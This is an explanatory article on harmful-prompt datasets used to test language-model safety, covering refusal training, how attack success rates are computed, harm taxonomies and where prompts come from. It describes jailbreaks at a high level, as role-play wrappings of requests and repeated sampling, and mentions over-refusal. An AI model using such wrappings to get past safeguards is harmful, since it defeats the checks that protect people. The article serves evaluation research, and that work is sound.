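# How the choice of harmful-prompt dataset defines what AI safety means

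## What is a harmful-prompt dataset, and what is it used for?

A harmful-prompt dataset is a list of requests that its makers think a language model should refuse or handle safely. The requests ask for help with things like financial scams, malicious software or hate speech. AdvBench, a list of 520 requests that Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the best known. Researchers send such a list to a chat model (a language model trained to hold a conversation, like ChatGPT or Claude), check its responses, and report a percentage as a finding about the model's safety.

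Many such lists now exist, and they differ in what counts as harm, how harmful requests are worded and what a model has to do to pass. The results are still all called safety. Knowing how models are trained to refuse and how a test turns answers into a number helps explain why the choice of list matters.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. At that stage, it has no particular tendency to decline requests. To train it to refuse harmful ones, people, or another model working from written guidelines, pair examples of such requests with good replies, usually a short refusal and sometimes a pointer to help. The developers then adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make such replies more likely. Often they then have the model write several answers to the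 same request, ask raters which is better, and train the model towards the preferred answers.

The training data must also include harmless requests, because a model trained on too many refusals starts to decline ordinary questions, a problem researchers call over-refusal. Training makes the model more likely to refuse some requests and answer others. Because nobody writes down the rule it ends up following, and it will receive requests that were in no training set, the only way to find out how it behaves is to test it.

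### From request to percentage

A test sends one request from the list to the model, records the answer and passes it to a scorer. The crudest scorers search the answer for stock phrases of apology. Others use a second language model as a judge, which reads the request and the answer, follows a set of instructions, and returns either a verdict or a mark on a scale. If it returns a mark, the answer counts as unsafe above a set threshold. The scorer includes the judge model, instructions, scale and threshold. A scorer can be used with a different list of requests, so *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) runs the requests from five benchmarks under the scorers of all five.

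Suppose a model is given 200 harmful requests, declines 150 and answers 50. The scorer labels 30 of those answers unsafe and passes the other 20, which are either too vague to help anyone or steer towards something innocent. The refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines, is 150/200, or 75%. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer the scorer labels unsafe, is 30/200, or 15%. The two rates don't add up to 100% because the 20 answers that passed count towards neither, so one rate can't be calculated by subtracting the other from 100%.

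If the same model declines 8 of 100 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 8%. This rate is needed alongside the other two because a model that refused everything would score a perfect 100% and 0% on the harmful list.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the test down formally. With $L$ for the model, $P_1, \dots, P_n$ for the requests, and $J$ for a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise, the simplest attack success rate is

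$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(P_i); P_i).$$

They also point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate is usually the share of requests that draw at least one unsafe answer, so it depends on how many times each request is tried. Chat models answer with some randomness, and a request that draws an unsafe answer 1% of the time will draw at least one in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, about 98%. One published comparison gave a new attack method a rate of 0.89 and an older one 0.31, but the new method had 392 chances to succeed on each request and the older one had only one.

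Metrics that share a name can also measure different things. Solanke (2026) catalogued safety benchmarks and their metrics in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that some attack success rates count every successful attempt while others grade severity, and that "safety score" can refer to quite different standards of success.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks

A plain harmful request asks for the harmful thing outright. A jailbreak changes the request to avoid refusal, for instance by setting it inside a role-play. In the notation above, a jailbreak is a transformation $\tau$ that turns the base request $P$ into a new prompt $\tau(P)$, and a plain request is the case where $\tau$ changes nothing. In both cases, the judge compares the answer with the original $P$.

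The dataset that supplies a jailbreak test's base requests determines what the test counts as harmful, however inventive the wrapping. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies six wrappings to each of AdvBench's 520 requests, producing 3,120 test prompts from the same 520 underlying requests.

The base requests tend to come from the same few sources. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that at least 23 used AdvBench or a subset of it, sometimes as few as 50 requests. It suggests that new studies use AdvBench so that their results can be compared with earlier work. Solanke counts more than 2,600 citations of AdvBench.

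*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks and two other safety problems. Benchmarks were cited more when their authors were prominent and when their code ran as supplied, which was true of only 39% of the repositories. Code quality made no detectable difference. These are correlations in a small set, and the study did not rate the harmful requests in the benchmarks. Still, an author's prominence and working code have little to do with how well a benchmark's requests represent harm.

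### Four uses

The most visible use is comparing models. HELM Safety, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, tests models on several datasets and scores them on each from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results for six models as of November 2025. On HarmBench, a dataset built to test refusal under attack, the scores ran from 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4 to 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On SimpleSafetyTests, the same six models all scored between 0.92 and 1.00. How much the models appeared to differ in safety therefore depended on the dataset.

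Developers and researchers also use harmful requests to train models to refuse. Datasets made for training are much rarer than those made for testing. One training dataset is WildJailbreak, which contains both plain and wrapped requests. Anyone who proposes a new training method then needs further requests to check that it worked. For example, *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) tests its method on requests from several datasets, including 320 plain requests from HarmBench and 749 requests from WildGuardTest, with and without jailbreaks.

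Many deployed systems supplement the chat model's own refusals with a guard model, a separate model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. It too has to learn the difference from labelled examples. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses more than a dozen public safety datasets to train and evaluate a small guard model. Mixing datasets has a drawback. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model, warns that existing datasets often define their categories in incompatible ways, which makes category-by-category comparison unreliable.

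The fourth use is in research on how refusal works inside a model. Researchers run harmful requests through the model, usually alongside a harmless control set, and look for differences in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Or they look for the parameters that refusal depends on, as *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) does with requests sampled from AdvBench. The harmless set deserves as much attention as the harmful one. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) fits a detector on 80% of a pool of about 206,000 activations from safe material and keeps the rest for testing. Some of the pool comes from the harmless parts of safety datasets and from correct refusals, but it also includes mathematics problems, programming tasks and general instructions. A harmful request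 differs from a mathematics problem in many ways besides being harmful, and a method that compares the two can pick up any of them.

### How many datasets there are, and how few get used

The fullest survey of the field is by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, in *SafetyPrompts*. They found 144 openly available text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and their cutoff of 17 December 2024. Growth was steep: 9 datasets up to the end of 2020, then 16, 17, 43 and 59 in the four years that followed. Their definition of safety is wide, and they sort the datasets by purpose:

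| Purpose | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad safety (several aspects at once) | 53 | HarmBench |
| Bias against social groups | 33 | BBQ |
| Narrow safety (one aspect) | 25 | SycophancyEval, on flattering the user |
| Value alignment (moral and social views) | 23 | ETHICS |
| Other, such as training content filters | 10 | ToxicChat |

Lists of requests that a model should refuse are therefore only part of the total, and most of them are in the "broad safety" row. Of the 144 datasets, 112 are only for evaluation, and just 6 consist of examples of good behavior made for training.

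Röttger and colleagues then checked which datasets developers use. They took the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, and read what the developers had published about each release. Thirteen releases reported no safety evaluation. Of the other 16, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed in-house data. Only 14 open datasets appeared across all 29 releases, 6 of them just once. The most common, with 8 appearances, was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods and has little to do with refusing. Nine widely used benchmark suites included 26 datasets between them, but 17 of those appeared in only one suite.

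Newer counts are higher. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Solanke catalogued 195 in April, of which only 7 qualified as "Popular", meaning a community standard or heavily cited. The surveys' inclusion rules differ too much for these totals to show a growth rate. They also disagree on the trend. Solanke found that the number of new benchmarks peaked in 2023 and fell 18% in 2024, whereas the SafetyPrompts count peaked in 2024.

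Developers still report few results on safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but according to AI News, its table for safety and related benchmarks is mostly blank, with only Claude Opus 4.5 having results on more than two of them and only GPT-5.2 having a result on StrongREJECT, another harmful-prompt dataset.

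### What the number is supposed to measure

Someone who exercises to lose fat might weigh themselves every morning on an accurate, consistent bathroom scale. The scale measures total weight, including muscle, so the reading can rise while they lose fat, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of body fat.

In measurement theory, a construct is the attribute a score is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score that way. For a refusal rate, the construct might be a tendency to refuse harmful requests, or something much broader, such as how little damage the model would do in public use. A 75% refusal rate could be decent evidence of that tendency but poor evidence of how much damage the model would do. Yu and colleagues think the field conflates the two. In their review, 79% of benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail rates,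 and they object to treating refusal rates as real-world outcomes.

Applying a definition of "unsafe" precisely doesn't help if the definition is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule under which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A scorer could apply that rule without error, and we would still learn nothing about safety from the scores.

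A sensible definition can still go astray in the scoring. If $\alpha$ is the true share of unsafe answers, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Take two models that both give unsafe answers exactly half the time. On the answers of one, the judge catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. On the answers of the other, which perhaps writes in a different style, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet the models come out at 46% and 60%, and one looks clearly safer than the other.

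A more basic problem is that some requests don't clearly violate the policies they were written to break. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another team had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. That team had reported attack success rates above 0.80 for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political uses, and had taken this as a weakness of the models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten political requests, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. The adult-content category had a similar problem. One of its requests asks how the subscription model of adult websites works, and an explanation counts as a successful attack.

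## What do the datasets count as harm?

Helping with a political campaign, giving legal advice and reciting a copyrighted song each count as a harm in some harmful-prompt datasets but not in others. The difference lies in each dataset's harm taxonomy, the list of categories its builders use to collect or label requests. The taxonomy determines what a model can fail on, and the number of requests in each category determines how much each kind of failure counts.

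### Where the categories come from

AdvBench has no taxonomy. The paper that introduced it, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), mentions themes such as profanity, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime but attaches no category to any request. Zou and colleagues say outright that they don't want to open a debate about what a model should be allowed to write. They wanted to see how well an attack got round a model's existing limits, so they chose content that most chat models already tried to avoid. (The paper rounds the number of requests to 500, while the released list has 520.)

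Four other datasets draw on usage policies, the rules that AI companies set for their customers. HEx-PHI, introduced in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), follows them most closely. Its 11 categories come from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and each contains 30 requests. For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose ten categories of ten requests with reference to OpenAI's policies alone. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarize the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write requests by hand. They also used research on malicious use.

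*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compares five companies' policies and keeps six categories that all five prohibit. StrongREJECT has no category for political campaigning or tailored financial advice, both of which HEx-PHI includes.

Other teams based their categories on research. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) collects instructions that a responsible model should not follow. Its five risk areas match five of the six in a 2022 survey of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. According to *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024), 117 of the 939 prompts in *Do-Not-Answer* concern harms that arise from simply talking to a chatbot, such as emotional dependence on it. None of the four policy-based lists has a category for these harms.

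In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) merged the taxonomies of ten earlier datasets. They broke up vague categories like "illegal activities", had GPT-4 sort the old requests into the new categories, and discussed whatever didn't fit. They repeated this until all four reviewing authors agreed that nothing needed changing. The final dataset has 44 categories, with ten requests in each. Nineteen cover crimes and torts (civil wrongs), largely as US law defines them.

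Aegis 2.0 (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for training guard models. It began with 12 core categories that overlapped with those of existing moderation tools and an earlier safety benchmark. When a harm fitted none of them, annotators could describe it in their own words, and the team turned those descriptions into nine finer categories. These included malware and copyright, which had no category among the original 12.

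A working group at MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, chose the categories for AILuminate. The group was open to all but made up mainly of researchers and engineers, and it made its design decisions by consensus (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). The benchmark has more than 24,000 test prompts (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*).

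The last two datasets in the table, from *BeaverTails* (2023) and *WildGuard* (2024), also serve as training data for guard models. Their entries are based on the descriptions in the Aegis 2.0 paper.

| Dataset | Contents | Categories | Origin of the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests | None | None |
| HEx-PHI | 330 requests | 11 | Usage policies of Meta and OpenAI |
| JailbreakBench | 100 requests | 10 | Usage policies of OpenAI |
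| HarmBench | 510 requests, 110 of them with images | 7 | Usage policies of four companies; research on misuse |
| StrongREJECT | 313 requests | 6 | What five companies' usage policies all prohibit |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 requests | 5 areas, divided into 12 harm types and 61 risk types | Research literature |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 requests | 44 | Ten earlier datasets; US law; usage policies |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 prompts and exchanges | 12 core, 9 finer | Moderation tools; an earlier benchmark; annotators' additions |
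| AILuminate | Over 24,000 prompts | 12 | Consensus of a working group |
| BeaverTails | Prompts with model answers | 14 | Own taxonomy |
| WildGuardMix | About 92,000 samples | None on the training part | – |

Dataset sizes copied from one paper to another aren't always reliable. For instance, Xie and colleagues list StrongREJECT at 346 requests, which is probably the size of an earlier version.

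### What each list leaves out

The datasets differ on whether copyright infringement counts as harm. Of HarmBench's 400 text-only requests, 100 are for the text of copyrighted books or song lyrics. AILuminate and SORRY-Bench each have a category for intellectual property, but HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT do not. Reciting lyrics on demand would therefore greatly worsen a model's results on HarmBench but probably not affect its results on those three.

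The datasets also differ on whether unlicensed advice counts as harm. JailbreakBench has a category for tailored legal, economic or medical advice, AILuminate has one for specialized advice, and SORRY-Bench has five for advice that a model may not be qualified to give. HarmBench and StrongREJECT have no such category. SORRY-Bench covers the promotion of political beliefs as well as fake news, while HarmBench's only political topic is election interference, which it treats as a kind of misinformation. AILuminate has no misinformation category, and it mentions elections only as a subject of specialized advice.

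Nearly every taxonomy includes hate speech, but some give it more space than others. HarmBench lists it as one of three topics under "harassment and bullying". StrongREJECT groups it with harassment and discrimination in one of its six categories. SORRY-Bench has a domain of five categories for it, although these also cover obscene language and libel.

The datasets treat weapons of mass destruction unevenly. HarmBench puts chemical and biological weapons in a category with illegal drugs, while AILuminate has a category for indiscriminate weapons. SORRY-Bench has one category of ten requests that covers biological and nuclear weapons, drugs, bombs and guns, and another ten requests under "human elimination and world domination".

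A dataset may include a type of harmful request without having a category for it. JailbreakBench has no weapons category, but a weapons request could fall under "physical harm". HarmBench puts encouragement of self-harm under harassment and help with suicide under illegal activities, so neither category's score shows how a model handles self-harm.

Having a category doesn't guarantee much coverage either. When Xie and colleagues sorted the requests from the ten earlier datasets into their own 44 categories, they found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily represented, appearing nearly three times as often as self-harm.

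### How category weights can reverse a ranking

An overall refusal rate is a weighted average. If $w_c$ is the share of a dataset's requests that fall in category $c$, and $r_c$ is the model's refusal rate there, then the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_c w_c\, r_c .$$

In an invented example, Model A refuses 95% of requests about weapons and hacking and 60% of requests involving hate and misinformation. Model B refuses 80% of the first group and 90% of the second.

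| Invented dataset | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% weapons and hacking, 20% hate and misinformation | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 82% |
| 20% weapons and hacking, 80% hate and misinformation | 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 90 = 88% |

Model A leads by 6 points on the first dataset and trails by 21 on the second. The two models would tie if weapons and hacking made up two-thirds of the requests. Changing the mix can reverse a ranking only if each model refuses more often than the other in at least one group of requests.

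Datasets differ enough to matter in how much weight they give each kind of harm. In SORRY-Bench, 20 of the 44 categories, and so 45% of the requests, fall into the domains that Xie and colleagues call "potentially inappropriate topics" and "potentially unqualified advice". In JailbreakBench, expert advice and government decision-making together account for 20% of the requests. StrongREJECT has no category for either.

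HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench give every category the same number of requests, which prevents one topic from accidentally dominating the rest but doesn't make the weights neutral. SORRY-Bench has as many requests about promoting a religion as about promoting terrorism. Splitting a topic into more categories also gives it more weight. SORRY-Bench has separate categories for general hacking and malware code, so computer crime gets twice the weight of all illegal weapons and drugs combined.

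A better set of weights would reflect how severe each harm is, how often people ask for it and how much a model's answer adds to the danger. Equal weighting takes none of this into account. Reporting results by category at least lets readers apply their own weights, and AILuminate gives a grade for each hazard as well as an overall one. But rates for small categories are imprecise, since with ten requests in a category, a single answer changes the rate by ten percentage points.

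### One taxonomy for three datasets

Another approach is to sort everyone's requests into a common set of categories. De Sá, de Senna and colleagues, in *UnifiedBench*, did this with AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They started from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency, which names misuse as a threat to AI systems but doesn't subdivide it into kinds of harm. They divided it into seven categories:

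- physical harm
- cybercrime
- exposure of private information
- disinformation
- toxicity, meaning hate speech and harassment
- compliance, meaning requests that push a chatbot outside the role its operator gave it
- illegal activities that fit nowhere else

The combined dataset has 810 requests: all 520 from AdvBench, the 200 "standard" text requests from HarmBench, 80 from JailbreakBench, and ten new ones. It omits JailbreakBench's other 20 requests because they duplicated requests already included. If an existing category had a direct counterpart in the combined dataset, its requests were moved there as a group. Two annotators read the rest, including all of AdvBench, and put each request in the most specific category that fitted.

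To map the three datasets onto a common taxonomy, De Sá and colleagues kept a distinction only if all three had a meaningful number of requests for it. They therefore dropped JailbreakBench's categories for economic harm and government decision-making, moved those requests to other categories, and merged sexual content into illegal activities. They also used only HarmBench's standard requests, which excluded its 100 copyright requests. These choices removed much of the difference in what the three datasets counted as harm, and anyone who uses the combined dataset adopts a new taxonomy with its own omissions.

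None of the three source datasets had a compliance category, so the ten new requests were added to fill it out. A customer-service chatbot that discusses a competitor's products would fail in this category, although few people would call that dangerous.

De Sá and colleagues then sent 70 requests, ten from each category, to two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Human reviewers judged seven answers from each model unsafe, an attack success rate of 10% for both. For each model, four of the seven unsafe answers were in the compliance category. Llama's other three concerned cybercrime and other illegal activities, while Qwen's were spread across disinformation, privacy and toxicity.

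The team concludes that robustness varies by category and that the two models have different weak spots, but three answers per model are too few to support the second conclusion. The compliance category, which none of the source datasets contained, has a clearer effect. Without it, each model would have 3 unsafe answers to 60 requests, a rate of 5%, and adding it doubled that rate for both models.

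### Sorting prompts by meaning

Bennion and colleagues tried to compare five datasets by the meaning of their prompts: Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, AILuminate and a dataset from the company Gretel. They calculated that they needed at least 1,635 prompts from each.

Their method first uses an embedding model called MiniLM to turn each prompt into a long list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. A technique called UMAP then reduces each list to two numbers, which give the prompt's position on a flat map. Finally, an algorithm called k-means divides the map into a chosen number of clusters, assigning each prompt to the nearest cluster center.

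To check how distinct the clusters were, the team used the silhouette score. For prompt $i$ it is

$$S(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))},$$

where $a(i)$ is the prompt's average distance from the others in its own cluster and $b(i)$ is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. If a prompt is 2 units from its own cluster on average and 4 from the next, it scores 0.5. The average over all prompts is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they run into each other.

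The best setup had a silhouette score of 0.470 (± 0.024). In a separate check on the number of clusters, six scored highest, at 0.455, while a second method suggested five. Bennion and colleagues chose six and describe the separation as clear. That description seems generous, since analysts often treat a silhouette score below 0.5 as a sign of fairly weak structure. K-means would also have produced six clusters even if the prompts had no natural groups.

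GPT-4 named each cluster based on four of its prompts, choosing from the Aegis 2.0 categories. The names included hate, suicide and self-harm, guns and illegal weapons, personal information, and criminal planning. On the map, Gretel's prompts were concentrated around privacy and WildGuardMix's around self-harm.

The labels weaken the claim to have found categories in the data. They come from the taxonomy of one of the five datasets compared, and that taxonomy also influenced the choice of six clusters over five. GPT-4 could answer "other" but never did. Four prompts are also a small sample for naming a cluster that may contain more than a thousand.

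The finding about WildGuardMix is particularly doubtful. In the Aegis 2.0 paper, Ghosh and colleagues analyzed WildGuardMix's topics and found suicide and self-harm poorly represented. Shaona Ghosh is an author of both papers. Both findings could be true if self-harm is rare in WildGuardMix but rarer still in the other datasets. A misnamed cluster would also explain the conflict.

Prompt length may also explain some of the apparent difference in harms. The median prompt has between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, roughly a sentence or two, but over 700 in Gretel's dataset and WildGuardMix, the two that stood out on the map. Long scenarios differ from one-line questions in style and in how much background they give, and embeddings reflect those differences as well as the topic.

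Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that length is a possible confound, that reducing the data to two dimensions loses information, that their significance threshold is 0.15 rather than the usual 0.05, and that findings about a cluster may not apply to individual prompts. Their study is reasonable evidence that the five datasets concentrate on different material, but much weaker evidence that harm comes in six kinds.

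### What follows from copying a usage policy

There is a good argument for building a dataset from usage policies, since someone should check whether a company's model goes along with uses the company prohibits. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* makes this case for HEx-PHI, and its scorer receives the text of the prohibited-use policy along with each answer. The score measures whether a model follows a company's rules, which can differ from whether it avoids harm, because a company may prohibit something that hurts people or something that could lead to a lawsuit.

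Companies also prohibit different things. According to Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's guidelines allow advice on adult content and Anthropic's don't. When they tested models on such requests, GPT-4 answered most of them, while Claude and Gemini models refused most. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for medical, financial, legal and similar advice, which fits a Google guideline against inaccuracies that could harm users. These models behaved roughly as their developers' policies required, but in an overall score the differences look like differences in safety. Xie and colleagues suggest that users of SORRY-Bench disregard any category they consider acceptable, so two teams that report a SORRY-Bench score may have measured different things.

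It is also hard to judge a single test request against a usage policy, because the policy governs what customers do. For example, OpenAI's ban on high-risk government decision-making is aimed at an official who lets a model decide a case. A question about how such a case might be decided doesn't show that anyone is doing that. This may help explain why Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among the ten political requests they examined.

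StrongREJECT avoids most of the disagreement by keeping only what all five companies prohibit. Souly and colleagues also checked that the latest models from the major providers refused every request they kept. This suits a test of jailbreaks, which needs requests that models normally refuse. But a list built this way can't reveal a harm that the industry has overlooked, because it leaves out any request the models were willing to answer. AdvBench has the same limitation. Its paper adds that the list may need adjusting as developers change what they prohibit, and a score on an old list still reflects the old rules.

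### Whose norms?

Categories based on law instead of company policy depend on which country's law is used. Hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. Xie and colleagues therefore kept hate speech separate from their crime categories, which still rely on US definitions. Souly and colleagues criticize an earlier dataset, MaliciousInstruct, for including a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed.

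People also disagree when they work from the same taxonomy. The 12 annotators of Aegis 2.0 agreed about 74% of the time, although they had written guidelines and regular feedback. They could label ambiguous cases "needs caution", which lets developers decide whether to block them. Most of the other datasets have no such label, and a request counts as harmful if it is on the list.

Bennion and colleagues warn that the datasets they studied reflect implicit Western views of harm. Working in another country doesn't necessarily change that. De Sá and colleagues, who are based in Brazil, built their taxonomy on a US government framework. Most of the Do-Not-Answer team worked at a university in Abu Dhabi, and their risk areas match those in the survey by Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at the London-based company DeepMind.

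Translating a benchmark doesn't change its harm categories. SORRY-Bench includes versions of its requests in Tamil, Malayalam and French, all sorted into the same 44 categories. Version 1.0 of AILuminate covered only US English, with French, Simplified Chinese and Hindi to follow. According to its paper, regional requirements and cultural differences will need attention later, but for now the benchmark treats all locales alike and applies the same safety policies in every language. A Hindi version would therefore test how a model responds in Hindi to harms that a working group listed for American English.

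## Where do the prompts come from, and how are they worded?

A taxonomy sets out which harms a dataset should cover, and the requests must then be written or generated. Of the 144 safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, people wrote 70 by hand, mostly the researchers who published them. Another 26 consist of filled-in templates. Language models generated everything in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Each method tends to produce a different kind of request.

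### Requests written by a language model

A language model wrote the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the team first wrote 50 instructions by hand. They then repeatedly gave five of these, picked at random, to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model without the usual training to refuse, and asked for ten more. Each request included only the five examples, not the model's earlier output, so repeats were likely. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520, or about 5%.

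DangerousQA, also known as HarmfulQ, has about 200 questions. According to *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), an early OpenAI model wrote them when asked for questions that fit six adjectives, including "racist", "illegal" and "toxic". A model given this task tends to write obvious examples of each adjective. Model-written questions can also be impossible to answer. Souly and colleagues found one that asks whether the user's symptoms mean cancer without describing any symptoms.

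*SafetyFlow* (2025) takes automation further by having a team of AI agents build the whole benchmark of 23,446 prompts. One agent produced the taxonomy, with 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories, some of which overlap.

A dataset's name can be misleading about how much of it a model wrote. Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-4 wrote the prompts in WildJailbreak, although its name suggests jailbreaks found in the wild. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) explains that the two models applied between two and seven of the tactics the dataset's builders had collected from real users to plain harmful requests. This produced 82,728 harmful training examples.

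### Requests written by researchers

Researchers who write requests by hand can choose them more carefully, and they tend to choose requests that are easy to defend in a paper. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues went through their candidates several times and removed or changed any that many people might make for innocent reasons. Their example is writing encryption functions, which both security developers and ransomware makers need. After this filtering, a refusal is almost always the right response, but the dataset has few ambiguous requests, where it is hard to decide whether to refuse.

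The HarmBench team also wanted some requests where a model would be more useful than a search engine. One team member spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to 20 random requests from each of three datasets. The search succeeded for 55% of the requests from MaliciousInstruct, 50% of those from AdvBench and none of those from HarmBench's "contextual" set, in which each request comes with background material such as a profile of the intended victim. This was a small test by someone with a stake in the result. It also didn't cover HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which have no background material and which the team modeled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition dataset.

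For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues wanted questions with factual answers that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. This makes scoring easier and lets researchers publish a model's answers without giving away anything dangerous. The team also avoided details of child abuse, torture and murder, so that other researchers wouldn't hesitate to share results. The most serious requests are therefore the least likely to be in the dataset.

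### Testers, templates and logs

Another method is to have people talk to a chatbot and try to make it misbehave. *LaMDA* (2022), on an early Google chatbot, prints its instructions to testers, who were to hold a conversation of five to ten exchanges, try at every turn to provoke an unsafe reply, and flag any they got. This method favors prompts that an ordinary person can think of in a few minutes. The testers also had no use for the answers, so they succeeded as soon as the chatbot said something bad. Someone planning a fraud needs instructions that work, and may ask several dull questions to get them.

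Templates are most common in tests for social bias. HolisticBias, for instance, has 26 sentence patterns, some with more than one gap, and around 600 descriptions of people to put in them. Röttger and colleagues count 459,800 test cases in total. Only the description changes, so a different response must be due to it. The drawback is that few people would type such sentences.

Researchers can also take requests from real conversations, but harmful ones are rare in chat logs and the logs are too large to read. So they usually run a toxicity classifier, a program that flags offensive text, and keep what it flags. *WildChat* (2024), which presents a million conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public, used two such classifiers. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.51% were sexual. That figure depends on both what users wrote and what the classifier was built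 to detect. A polite request for help with tax fraud contains nothing offensive and could easily go unflagged.

Few safety datasets use real conversations. ToxicChat is an exception, which *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes as based on what people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna.

### Which datasets borrow from which

Many datasets contain requests from earlier ones. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their data from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. They see this as a sign that the field is maturing. Reuse saves work, but it also makes new datasets less independent of old ones than they look.

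| Dataset | Requests | Known debts to earlier lists |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (standard set) | 200 | Modeled on AdvBench and the 2023 competition dataset |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the competition dataset |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 from AdvBench, 67 from six other sources |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 26 identical to requests in earlier datasets |

Most of StrongREJECT's 92 borrowed requests come from lists that a language model wrote: 25 from AdvBench, 35 from DAN, 12 from MaliciousInstruct and 11 from HarmfulQ. Souly and colleagues criticize model-written requests and discarded most of those they found. They kept only 25 of AdvBench's 520 after removing near-copies, vague questions and anything current models would readily answer.

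The figure for SORRY-Bench probably understates how much it draws on earlier work. Xie and colleagues started from the requests in ten older datasets and rewrote them all as instructions, so a borrowed question would no longer match its source word for word. They also wrote many new requests, and their comparison of the wording suggests that a substantial share of the dataset is new or heavily changed.

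Borrowed requests can also appear under another name. *Safe Transformer* (2026) tests its method on three benchmarks, including AdversarialQA, which it describes as 500 questions that use "indirect phrasing or elaborate instructions". At least two of the five examples it prints appear word for word in the AdvBench paper. A reader who saw good results on AdvBench in one paper and on AdversarialQA in another could easily take them for separate findings.

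Researchers often remove duplicates when they combine datasets, but this may remove few prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and a fifth dataset, and removing those that appeared in more than one left 1,946. *REACT* (2026), a study of how to control a model's step-by-step reasoning, was more careful. Its main test uses 273 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, a subset independent of the sources of its training data. It also reports how many prompts its datasets share, though it counts only those that match exactly when differences in spacing and capitalization are ignored.

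### Why agreement between related datasets proves little

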